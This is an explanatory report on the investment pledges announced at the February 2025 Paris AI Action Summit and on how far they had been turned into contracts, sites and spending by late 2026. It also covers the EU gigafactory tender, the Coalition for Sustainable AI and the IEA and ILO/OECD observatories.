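# Investment pledges and sustainability coalitions at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

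## What was announced at the Paris summit, and by whom?

The AI Action Summit, held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It dealt mainly with AI safety, which means preventing severe harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of control. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France, with India as co-chair, planned a wider programme for Paris. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate theme, and the closest to it was trust in AI.

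In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that past summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety, but "this Summit is focused on action". Much of that action was financial. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of AI investment in France, and the Commission launched InvestAI, with a target of €200 billion for Europe. Most of this money was pledged, meaning that an investor or government publicly stated that it intended to spend a sum but was not bound to do so until contracts or budgets followed. The summit also produced a sustainability coalition, two observatories and a declaration, the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain did not join.

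Macron said France's €109 billion was the equivalent of Stargate, a project to build data centres in the United States for up to $500 billion. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) quotes him as saying "it's the same ratio". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had launched Stargate with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. (A data centre is a building full of computers. Its size is measured by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts; 1 GW is 1,000 MW.)

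Macron's claim that the €109 billion was France's equivalent of Stargate is right by population. The sum was worth $112 billion at the exchange rate of the day, or 22% of Stargate, and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. By size of economy, the French total was more than twice the equivalent. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), from the think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, puts France's GDP at about 10% of that of the US, which would make the equivalent $50 billion. But the think tank also estimated that France would need €200 to 250 billion for Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to match its share of the world economy. Both the French and Stargate figures were pledges, and they had an investor in common. The Emirati firm MGX was backing Stargate and was also due to provide the first money for the largest French project.

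### The €109 billion

Macron gave the €109 billion figure on French television on Sunday 9 February and repeated it to investors at the Grand Palais the next day. Business France, the state agency that works to attract foreign companies, itemised it in its summit brochure, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), under the heading "More than €109 billion". The table follows that list and adds the lower figure for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Fortune (2025) took from a statement by the French presidency, and Brookfield's five-year period, which The Edge Singapore reported.

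| Investor | Sum (€ billion) | Purpose | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | 30 to 50 | AI campus of up to 1 GW | None; details of a first phase due at an investment summit later in 2025 |
| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | Up to 15 for data centres through its subsidiary Data4, 5 for related infrastructure | Five years |
| Fluidstack (UK) | 10, as a first instalment | Supercomputer of up to 1 GW | Launch in 2026 |
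| Amazon (US) | 6 | Cloud computing infrastructure | To 2031 |
| Digital Realty (US) | Over 5, plus up to 1 more | Data centres around Paris and Marseille | From 2020; no date for the extra 1 |
| Apollo (US) | Up to 5 | Finance for energy projects | None |
| Evroc (Sweden) | Up to 4 | 96 MW data centre at Mougins | Completion in 2025 |
| Prologis (US) | Over 3.5 | 400 MW project near Paris | Delivery in 2030 |
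| Iliad (France) | Over 3 | Data centres, AI chips, a research laboratory | None |
| Equinix (US) | Over 0.63 | Data centres | None |
| Telehouse (Japan) | 0.4 | Space for up to 25,000 AI chips | Operation by 2026 |
| Sesterce (France) | 0.4 | Data centre in the Drôme, as a first phase | None for this phase; 600 MW in all by 2028 |
| Mistral (France) | No sum | Computing cluster south of Paris | Running by summer 2025 |
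| Eclairion (France) | No sum | Second data centre site, in the Pays de la Loire | None |
| **Total** | **88.9 to 108.9** | | |

Macron also named two French companies as participants, the telecoms operator Orange and the defence group Thales. Neither appears in Business France's list of infrastructure projects.

The listed investments total about €109 billion only if the UAE campus is counted at €50 billion, the top of its range. The sum is then €108.9 billion, and the several entries listed as "over" a given amount could account for the difference. With the campus at €30 billion, the total is €88.9 billion. Other entries are also uncertain. Brookfield's data centres are "up to" €15 billion, Apollo's finance is up to €5 billion, evroc's site could absorb up to €4 billion at full capacity, and Digital Realty would "potentially" add another €1 billion. Together with the campus, these entries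 make up €75 billion, more than two thirds of the total. So €109 billion was close to a ceiling on what these investors had said they might spend, though Macron described it as an amount that the summit had "confirmed".

The entries also measure different things, so the total doesn't show how much computing power France was going to get. The sums come to €30 to 50 billion per gigawatt for the UAE campus, about €42 billion for evroc's data centre, under €9 billion for Prologis and about €7.5 billion for Digital Realty. The most likely reason for the gap is that some sums include chips and others don't. Evroc designed its site for up to 50,000 chips and presumably included their cost, whereas Prologis and Digital Realty are property companies that put up buildings for others to fill. At the UAE campus's price per gigawatt, Fluidstack's €10 billion would pay for at most a third of its promised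 gigawatt, which fits the company's description of the money as initial.

#### Was any of it public money?

Accounts differ. SiliconANGLE counted €10 billion from Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, towards the total. So did the law firm Goodwin: Goodwin's *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) describes the €109 billion as a mix of private and public contributions, with Bpifrance's money going to AI companies and specialised funds up to 2029. (Goodwin's public column also includes the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of private companies and investors, so its sorting is not reliable.)

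The better evidence suggests that Bpifrance's €10 billion pledge was separate from the €109 billion. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, called the sum "109 milliards d'investissements privés, étrangers et français" (private investment, foreign and French). *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), from France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, also classed it as private and mainly for data centres. Business France's list omits Bpifrance's pledge, and adding it gives €118.9 billion with the UAE at the top of its range or €98.9 billion with the UAE at the bottom, neither of which matches €109 billion.

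The word "private" needs two qualifications. The largest pledge came from an agreement between the French and UAE governments, which Macron and the UAE's president signed in Paris. The French state also later became involved in that campus. The Cour des comptes describes the developer as a joint venture of Bpifrance, an Emirati investment fund and two large AI companies. The UAE pledge may therefore include some public capital, though nobody stated an amount in February 2025.

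France offered the investors mostly non-financial help. The government had picked out 35 sites, some with room for 1 GW, and was considering a fast track to connect the largest projects to the grid by 2028 or 2029. A bill before parliament would shorten legal challenges and remove data centres from the remit of the national commission for public debate. Macron told the investors "Plug, baby, plug", referring to France's surplus nuclear electricity. The offer also included less prominent financial incentives. Business France advertised a tax rebate of €10.50 per megawatt-hour for large data centres that meet certain conditions, and a €5.70 discount on network fees for steady high-voltage users. A 1 GW campus that qualified for both and ran at full power all year would save about €140 million annually.

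Direct public spending on AI was much smaller than the sum Macron announced. The Cour des comptes found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for its national AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, about 1% of that sum. The next phase of the strategy, which the government launched around the time of the summit, included €100 million for French cloud providers and €70 million for computing capacity, but both amounts were already in an earlier cloud plan.

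#### How much of it was new?

A good part of the €109 billion was already public. The French presidency had announced the UAE campus on Thursday 6 February, three days before Macron's interview. *Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025), a Reuters list of the pledges, traced Amazon's money to the May 2024 meeting of Choose France, the government's annual investment summit, where Amazon had promised €1.2 billion as part of a €6 billion plan running to 2031. Digital Realty's first €5 billion covered 13 data centres in a programme that began in 2020, and the company was due to complete one of the main sites in 2025.

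Without Amazon's €6 billion and Digital Realty's €5 billion, the total falls to about €98 billion. Excluding the UAE campus as well leaves at most €48 billion that was new on 9 February, including €20 billion from Brookfield. Even €48 billion is a high estimate, because Iliad described its €3 billion as an increase on an existing programme.

The choice of which old pledges to count looks arbitrary. Amazon and Microsoft both made pledges at the same 2024 event, but Business France put Amazon's in the main list and Microsoft's €4 billion in a separate passage on earlier announcements. Without Amazon's pledge, the list would have totaled just under €103 billion.

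### InvestAI

Von der Leyen announced on 11 February that InvestAI could "top up by EUR 50 billion". A group called the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion, so Europe would mobilise €200 billion in total. When the Commission says "mobilise", it counts both public money and the private money it expects that public money to attract.

The €150 billion makes up three quarters of the target. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, had launched the Champions Initiative the day before, with more than 60 European companies as members, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral.

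Fortune (2025) reported that international investors, rather than those companies, had "earmarked" the money. The launch release, which survives in Electronic Specifier's *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, identifies the investors as more than 20 investment firms, including Blackstone, KKR, EQT and General Catalyst itself. The firms "stand ready" to spend the €150 billion over five years, but only when Europe succeeds in creating a "competition-driven AI framework with viable investment opportunities", and the initiative wanted drastically simpler AI rules as part of that. The sum mixes new capital with funds the firms had already raised, and it covers any business that applies AI, as well as energy and data centres. General Catalyst's *Launching the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'* (2025) gives no figure. When a journalist later asked for details for Communications of the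 ACM's *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*, a spokeswoman for the initiative repeated only that the investors stood ready.

The word "mobilise" suggests that public money draws in private money that would not otherwise have been invested. In Paris, private investors announced their figure first and said it was conditional on regulatory reform. The Commission then added its own figure. The ratio of one public euro to three private ones therefore does not show how much private investment the public euro would cause.

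The public €50 billion was not new money either, at least at first. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) names three existing programmes as the initial sources, namely Digital Europe, which funds the use of digital technology such as supercomputers; Horizon Europe, which funds research; and InvestEU, which provides guarantees that let public banks back riskier projects. Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU gives them for regional development. The Commission published no breakdown of the €50 billion by source. All these sources belong to the EU's 2021–2027 budget, and the Cour des comptes concluded in November 2025 that the practical effect of the year's European AI announcements still depended on the next budget.

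The Commission set aside €20 billion of the €200 billion for one defined project, a fund for four AI gigafactories, which averages €5 billion a site. A gigafactory is a planned computing site with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times the scale of an AI factory. AI factories are the EU's smaller computing centres attached to public supercomputers, and they had a separate €10 billion from the EU and member states. Von der Leyen distinguished that money from the new announcement, saying of the €10 billion, "This is not a promise – it is happening right now".

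The gigafactory fund was also meant to use a small public share to attract private capital. The Commission described a layered fund, with shares that carry different risks and returns, in which the EU budget would "derisk" the other partners' investment. In such funds, the public investor usually holds the layer that takes the first losses. For example, a €100 million fund might have €20 million of public money in that layer and €80 million of private money above it. If the fund lost €15 million, the private investors would lose nothing. If it lost €30 million, they would lose €10 million, instead of the €24 million they would lose if all investors shared losses in proportion to their investment. A pension fund that would refuse the project on ordinary terms might accept it on these. However, taxpayers would bear most of the early losses, and some of the protection may go to investors who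 would have invested anyway. The Commission did not say in February 2025 how large the public layer would be.

The French and European totals should not be added together, because they may overlap. The Champions Initiative's €150 billion could go to data centres anywhere in Europe, including France. None of the ten investment firms named in its release appears in the French list, but the release does not name the others.

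### Four kinds of promise

Business France's list consists of investors' intentions, and each company decides for itself whether to go ahead. Even the more formal entries, Fluidstack's agreement with the French government and Telehouse's with an engineering firm, were memorandums of understanding, which normally record a plan without obliging anyone to carry it out.

The €200 billion is a mobilisation target, and the Commission controls only part of the money. It could miss the target because of other people's decisions, or claim success for spending that would have happened anyway. The €20 billion gigafactory fund is easier to check because it has a defined purpose and number of sites.

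France and two UN agencies also launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, a voluntary body whose members sign up to shared aims but are not required to act on them. The launch included no investment total. The two observatories, one on AI's energy use and one on its effects on work, are standing programmes that gather and publish data but cannot regulate. They cost little compared with a gigawatt data-centre campus, and anyone can check whether they have published the promised data.

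## How much of the promised money has been committed or spent?

By December 2026, investors had disclosed signed contracts for only a small part of the French total, and an even smaller part had gone into computers that were already running. The EU had committed about €1 billion to gigafactories but had not yet chosen who would build them.

The French government's tally counts sites and megawatts, not euros. *Rencontres des Centres de données*, a press release of 30 January 2026 from the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, covers 13 companies that made announcements at the Paris summit or at two later investment events. More than 75% of them (at least ten) had secured a site or were securing one. The state had by then identified 63 suitable sites, up from 35 in February 2025, and developers had secured 26. Companies were seeking 28.6 GW of power in total, and about a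 fifth of that, 5.8 GW, had both a site and a grid connection commitment.

A site with a grid commitment still needs much more work before it becomes a data centre. The ministry also combined the three events in its tally and named no companies, so the tally doesn't show whether the projects behind the two largest pledges after the UAE's, Brookfield's €20 billion and Fluidstack's €10 billion, had moved beyond choosing a site.

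Mistral's computing cluster, which the February 2025 list included without a sum, is the clearest case of a promise that has led to working computers. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, reported in 2026 that Mistral's first deployment was operating with 18,000 of its GB200 systems. Mistral has also borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance, to buy 13,800 newer Nvidia chips for Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders. The loan is "limited recourse", which means that if the project fails the lenders can claim mainly on its own assets and income, so they must have expected the computers to earn enough to repay it.

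These sites are small, however. Nvidia puts the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel at 44 MW, and w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) reports a 10 MW site at Les Ulis, due to be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026. Together they have less than 4% of the capacity planned for the UAE's campus.

Digital Realty's spending is harder to judge. The company said in evidence to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it ran 17 data centres in France, 13 around Paris and four in Marseille. That count doesn't show how much of its pledged €5 billion it has spent, because the company has been in France for 26 years and some of the centres presumably predate the programme it pledged.

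### The Fouju campus

The UAE's pledge of €30 to 50 billion led to Campus AI, a planned group of data centres at Fouju, 45 km south-east of Paris. In May 2025, the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia founded a joint venture to build it (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). By then, the planned capacity had grown from 1 GW to 1.4 GW.

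The partners keep their shareholders' agreement confidential, but Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship "sovereign" data center project*, worked out the ownership from the French company registry: MGX holds 70%, Bpifrance 25%, Nvidia 4% and Mistral 1%. Through Bpifrance, the French state therefore owns a quarter of the company behind the largest pledge described as private. The developers refused to discuss the finances at public meetings, calling them trade secrets, according to several people who attended.

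The campus has moved quickly through the administrative stages. The table follows the timeline from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, in *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), and adds a construction contract reported in Pattanaik's *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site* (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Public consultation | 13 October to 23 November 2025 |
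| Contract with RTE, the grid operator, for a fast-track connection | 26 January 2026 |
| Public inquiry | 30 April to 30 May 2026 |
| Contract with the builder Eiffage for a substation and shared infrastructure, over €120 million | Reported 3 June 2026 |
| Environmental permits | 29 July 2026 |
| Building permit for the first phase | 28 August 2026 |
| Start of first-phase works | September 2026 |
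| Opening of the first three data centres | Early 2028 (planned) |

Most of the construction probably remains to be done. Archaeologists were due to dig on 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026, and the first-phase works are scheduled for 2027 and 2028, according to the timeline's overview. The first phase is only a fraction of the campus, which CNDP (2026), the national commission for public debate, describes as about a dozen data centres on some 70 hectares, with a new substation and two 400-kilovolt lines.

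Estimates of the Fouju project's cost differ by a factor of six. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report carried by Terra Daily, gives €50 billion, and a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale gives €30 to 50 billion. But *Nvidia and MGX to Establish What Will Be Europe’s Largest AI Data* (2025), published by the law firm Akin when the partners founded the joint venture, cites a reported investment of €8.5 billion. For 1.4 GW, the lowest figure works out to about €6 billion per gigawatt and the highest to about €36 billion. The lowest may exclude the chips, as some sums on the February list seem to, or cover only the first phase. Eiffage's contract is worth about 1.4% of the lowest figure and 0.2% of the highest, though the partners may have signed other contracts without publicising them.

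Campus AI also has a first customer, Mistral, which secured up to 200 MW in June 2026, a seventh of the planned capacity. Much of the rest may go to foreign customers. Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* reports that a Bpifrance representative told a parliamentary hearing in July that most of the demand came from US companies.

Opponents had filed five legal challenges by 9 October 2026, four of them new, according to *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), an Atlantico opinion column hostile to the challenges. The challenge that Compare the Cloud described in August had three grounds: the site's 613 backup generators, small leaks of persistent pollutants from the cooling fluids, and waste heat, only part of which the operators would recover. Under French law, a challenge to a permit does not stop the work unless a judge orders a suspension. It can still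 cause delay, because lenders are often reluctant to finance a building whose permit a court might cancel.

### Why projects stall

In December 2025, RTE judged that low-carbon power was abundant in France and that the country had entered a phase of overcapacity, according to the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group on digital technology and electrification. But getting a very large supply to one place is difficult and can require new lines and substations. Even at the five sites on the government's fast track, where developers could connect more than 700 MW each, the connection takes three to four years.

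Developers also request more grid capacity than they will use. *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026), by the consultancy Sia Partners, explains that they file connection requests as early as possible, before making a final decision to invest. RTE had signed agreements for 4.5 GW by September 2024 and was processing requests for another 4.5 GW by mid-2025. Early filing creates an artificial "reservation" of the grid, with projects that may never be built holding capacity that others could use.

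According to Compare the Cloud, RTE said that data centres connected in the past two or three years were using on average about 20% of the capacity they had requested. At that rate, Fouju would draw 280 MW of its 1.4 GW. The share should rise because new data centres fill up gradually, but the 5.8 GW in the ministry's tally is still a poor guide to how much computing France will get. The 28.6 GW that developers were seeking is a worse guide. It is about 42 times the installed capacity of the Paris market, Europe's third largest, which EY (2025) puts at 683 MW at the end of 2024.

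The consultancy also found that land and power were getting harder to secure, especially north of Paris, and that zoning rules and local opposition could slow or block projects. In the village of Fouju, which has an annual budget of €650,000, the mayor expects the campus to bring in millions of euros a year, which could pay for pavements, school repairs or home help. The developers promise 300 to 500 jobs. But the regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary", and the environmental group FNE 77 argued that the planning documents played down the disruption. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May 2026.

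None of this had stopped the campus by the autumn. It went from joint venture to building permit in 15 months. But opponents were also organising beyond single sites. In November 2026, Euronews' *En Europe, plus de 100 organisations réclament un moratoire* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations across Europe were calling for a moratorium on large data centres.

### The pledges of Choose France 2026

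The government collected new pledges at Choose France on 1 June 2026, while developers were still seeking permits for the 2025 projects. SoftBank, the Japanese group behind Stargate, promised up to €75 billion. MGX signed a deal for a second campus. According to The National (2026), the deal could bring the capacity of MGX's French sites to 3 GW and "doubles the initial investment" of the partners.

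Published totals for the event range from €93 billion to over €110 billion. One guess is that the lower total leaves out MGX's second campus, which would explain about half the gap if that campus costs another €8.5 billion. SoftBank's pledge is a larger source of uncertainty because it is for "up to" a stated amount and makes up about four fifths of the lower total and two thirds of the higher one.

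SoftBank was not on the February 2025 list, so its money would be additional to the €109 billion. MGX's money may already be part of that total. If the Fouju campus accounts for only €8.5 billion of the UAE's 2025 pledge, the pledge could also cover a second campus at the same price. Adding the 2025 and 2026 totals could therefore count some Emirati money twice.

### The gigafactory tender

The EU has moved more slowly than France, but its commitments are easier to trace. In 2025 the Commission invited companies to express interest in building gigafactories. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming", and Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links that response to the later increase from four sites to seven. The expressions of interest required little from companies and were not binding.

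The legal basis followed at the start of 2026, with Regulation 2026/150. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation allowed public bodies to support a gigafactory by paying part of the cost of its computing infrastructure or by promising to buy an equivalent amount of computing time.

The tender, which opened on 30 July 2026, uses the second method. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, runs it. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion for as many as seven sites, and the Commission expected at least €20 billion from private investors. Public bodies agree in advance to buy computing time and pay once the computers are running, rather than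 paying for construction. The EU can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match its contribution.

Suppose a gigafactory needs €4 billion of computing infrastructure. The EU could commit at most €680 million. If the states matched that, public bodies would promise to buy €1.36 billion of computing time, or 34% of the cost. The operator would have to finance the whole €4 billion in advance, along with the buildings and the power supply. It would need other customers to cover the remaining €2.64 billion and the running costs. The public promise helps mainly because the operator can show it to lenders as guaranteed income.

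The tender splits the risk differently from the layered fund the Commission described in February 2025, in which taxpayers would have borne the first losses. Taxpayers pay nothing under the tender for a site that never opens, but they may be obliged to buy computing time that has become cheaper elsewhere.

Only a small part of the public money is certain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget. Another €4 billion depends on the budget that starts in 2028, which EU governments and the European Parliament have yet to adopt. Seven sites like the one in the example would need up to €4.76 billion from the EU, almost the full €5 billion. The committed €1 billion is therefore enough to start a programme of seven gigafactories but not to complete it. It would cover the maximum EU share for one site and about half of a second. If EuroHPC instead divided it equally among seven sites,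 it could support about €840 million of computing infrastructure at each, roughly a fifth of the amount in the example.

#### Deadlines and bids

EuroHPC first set a tender deadline of 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended it to 3 December after receiving no offers. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline again for the first of the tender's two lots, to 4 February 2027. The deadline for the second lot remained 3 December.

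The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline proves little, because bidders for a project of several billion euros gain nothing by submitting early and need to know how much their governments will contribute. The second delay is more informative. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that EuroHPC granted it to give member states time to commit funding, which suggests that some governments had not yet secured the money to match the EU's.

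The names of the second lot's bidders were not public when the lot closed, but at least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, had announced that it would take part in the tender. The group plans a single gigafactory spread over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, though in mid-November it had yet to choose the Swedish site. EuroHPC expected to award contracts by early 2027, and winners must begin operating within 18 months of signing. Even on the original timetable, the first gigafactory might not open until the second half of 2028.

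#### American customers

The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way for Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Open Future, a European think tank, objects that the tender lets the largest cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose long contracts make a site financially viable. The biggest of these companies are American. Under the tender, anchor customers may also keep operational control of the services they run there, and those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". European public money could therefore help build data centres that strengthen Amazon, Microsoft and Google in Europe. The chips will be American in any case (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

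In the example above, public purchases cover about a third of the computing infrastructure. The Commission argues that European AI companies may be too few or too small to use the rest at first, and that global customers would make a site viable in its early years. Bidders who rely on a few global customers must present a "clear, proportionate, and time-bound strategy" for attracting a wider range of European users. The Commission's impact assessment for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act supports this reasoning. It found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to the big three American firms because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

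That evidence also supports the objection. If American contracts pay back faster at the start, they will probably still do so later, and an operator will have little commercial reason to replace them. The safeguard therefore depends on EuroHPC's willingness to enforce the timetable that a winning bidder proposes. Open Future also questions whether European companies, researchers and public bodies will need computing on this scale. The EU is building ahead of that demand, which steers European AI towards methods that require very large data centres.

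### The other €170 billion

If all €30 billion of the gigafactory plan counts towards InvestAI, €170 billion of the €200 billion target remains. Under the February 2025 split between public and private money, €40 billion of the remainder would come from public funds and €130 billion from private investors.

Neither the public €50 billion nor the private €150 billion has its own tender, with conditions and dates that outsiders could check. The public money has no published breakdown, so an ordinary research grant for AI could count towards the target. The private money is even harder to trace. Mistral belongs to the EU AI Champions Initiative, but it borrowed its $830 million from banks, and there is no published rule for deciding whether such a loan is part of the initiative's €150 billion. Some companies already use the name InvestAI for the gigafactories alone. The Nordic-Baltic group,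 for example, described it as a plan to raise €30 billion.

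## What do the sustainability coalition and the observatories do?

The summit's coalition and two observatories should be judged by what they have produced and whether it could affect the data centres investors are planning.

### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

The French government started the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The coalition's founding document divides participants into "members", which are companies, associations and research institutions, and "supporters", which are governments and international organisations. Members contribute to projects or propose their own. Supporters can lead projects too, but their main job is to keep sustainable AI on the agenda of international meetings.

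Both groups endorse a "shared vision" with two aims. The first is to reduce the environmental harm that AI causes through mining, water use and electronic waste as well as electricity use. The second is to use AI for environmental ends, such as managing power grids and monitoring deforestation.

The coalition sits under the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability, which dates from 2021 and is led by UNEP, the ITU and the UN Development Programme. It is not a legal entity, and organisations join by filling in an online form, with no binding or financial commitment. The vision calls for common ways to measure AI's environmental effects and for companies to report them, but it sets no targets or deadlines and doesn't oblige members to report anything.

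Two versions of the launch announcement, both dated 11 February 2025, give different counts. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners and ten countries. UNEP's release of the same title (2025), posted six days later, reports over 100 partners and eleven countries. Neither explains the difference, but organisations were probably still signing up. The minister's quoted count also rose, from more than 80 members in the French version to more than 90 in UNEP's.

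The ten governments in the French version are Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom supported the coalition although it did not sign the Paris statement. The companies include Nvidia, AMD, IBM, SAP, Salesforce, Baidu, Mistral and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models.

Several of the coalition's founding members were also involved in the plans to build data centres. Data4, Equinix and Telehouse had data centres on the €109 billion list. Three of the four partners in the Fouju campus (Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral) were founding members, but MGX, the majority owner, was not.

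Some of the largest users of computing power stayed out of the coalition. Sustainable Tech Partner noted at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. By mid-2026, the coalition's *Members & Supporters* page still did not list either of them, or Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, and its only Google-related entry was a local group of developers in Brunswick. But the page shows fewer names than the coalition claims to have, so a company's absence from it is weak evidence that the company hasn't joined.

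#### What it has produced

In a 2026 presentation, the Coalition for Sustainable AI claims about 220 members and the support of 23 countries and international organisations. Later members include Arm, Nokia and TotalEnergies. India, Italy, Cyprus and Kosovo have joined the supporting governments. The United States and China, the two largest data-centre markets, are not listed among them.

Much of the coalition's work is publicising what others do. Its online directory lists 41 projects that use AI for environmental ends and 25 that try to reduce AI's own footprint. It has also run networking events, appeared at UN conferences and set up a group on AI and the oceans with more than 30 members.

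Progress on measurement has been slower. For the Paris summit, more than 30 partners drew up a roadmap for standards on AI's environmental impact, meant to coordinate the main international standards bodies. More than a year later, the coalition still described that work as "ongoing". Another project, led by a small company called Resilio, is due to assess generative AI over its whole life cycle by the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland, using up to 16 environmental indicators. When the coalition presented the project in 2026, only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed that it would take part.

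The coalition had a visible part in the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and it counts two of the summit's products among its own workstreams. One is a competition to compress AI models, which means shrinking trained models so they use less energy with little loss of accuracy. The other is a set of voluntary principles that encourage governments to favour efficient hardware and models in their purchasing. Before the summit, *People, Planet, Progress*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, had called for an international agreement on the climate effects of AI computing, and the principles fall well short of that.

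The coalition also planned to release a purchasing guide for public bodies in the second half of 2026. The guide could have more effect than the shared vision, because a public buyer can refuse a supplier that won't disclose its energy use. The public bodies due to buy computing time from the EU's gigafactories are an obvious audience for it.

### The energy observatory

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, runs the observatory on energy and AI. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, announced the observatory at the Paris summit and promised to launch it on 10 April 2025, according to *AI observatory to be launched by IEA* (Jones, 2025). The IEA published a large report in April and opened the observatory in June.

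The IEA's *Energy and AI Observatory* covers how much energy AI needs and how energy companies use AI. It offers regional data on electricity use and planned data centres. It opened with 20 case studies, which the IEA chose after a public call. One describes schools in Stockholm that use AI to run their heating and ventilation more efficiently.

Most of the consumption figures are estimates, because there are no comprehensive global statistics on data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates it from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. In a simplified example, 1 GW of servers running at an average of 60% of full power would use about 5.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, plus the electricity for cooling. For its forecast, the IEA uses the computer industry's projections of shipments over the next five years, especially of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

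The method relies on a physical quantity that is fairly easy to track, but it can't replace figures from the companies. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) had to derive its estimate for Amazon's data centres from the company's water figures.

The report's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The central forecast for 2030 is 950 TWh, around 3% of the world's electricity demand, with about 465 TWh of that used by AI-focused centres. This implies growth of about 14% a year, a little slower than in 2025. Euronews reported the same outlook in November 2026 in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*.

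The IEA surrounds this central forecast, its Base Case, with three others:

| Case | What the IEA assumes |
|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Companies and consumers adopt AI faster, and suppliers overcome shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections |
| High Efficiency | Demand for AI matches the Base Case, but smaller models and better software reduce the energy it needs |
| Headwinds | AI spreads more slowly, earns less than investors hope and meets local obstacles |

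In the Lift-Off Case of the IEA's 2025 report, electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The agency has since moved that case closer to the Base Case through 2030, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and turbines are limiting how fast anyone can build. The cases diverge after that. The 2025 report's projections for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

Efficiency alone doesn't determine which case is right. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had recently been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But video generation and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query, and both are becoming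 more common.

The IEA also estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, which provides a way to check the investment pledges. The UAE's pledge of €30 to 50 billion for a campus of up to 1 GW is in line with that estimate. The lowest published estimate for Fouju, €8.5 billion for 1.4 GW, is far too low to include the chips for the whole campus.

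### The network on AI and work

The second observatory is a network of existing ones. The International Labour Organisation (ILO), the UN's labour agency, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, run the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. Participation is voluntary and open to publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profit organisations. According to Kumar (2026) in *AI@Work Labs*, the participants agreed to study how AI and algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor or assess work) affect jobs, working conditions and inclusion. They also want to make their methods similar enough to compare countries.

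It includes a smaller network of five research laboratories: LaborIA in France, the Institute for the Future of Work in Britain, Obvia in Canada, and public institutes in Brazil and Poland. The laboratories study particular workplaces to complement the observatories' mostly statistical work. They began organising in February 2024, a year before the summit.

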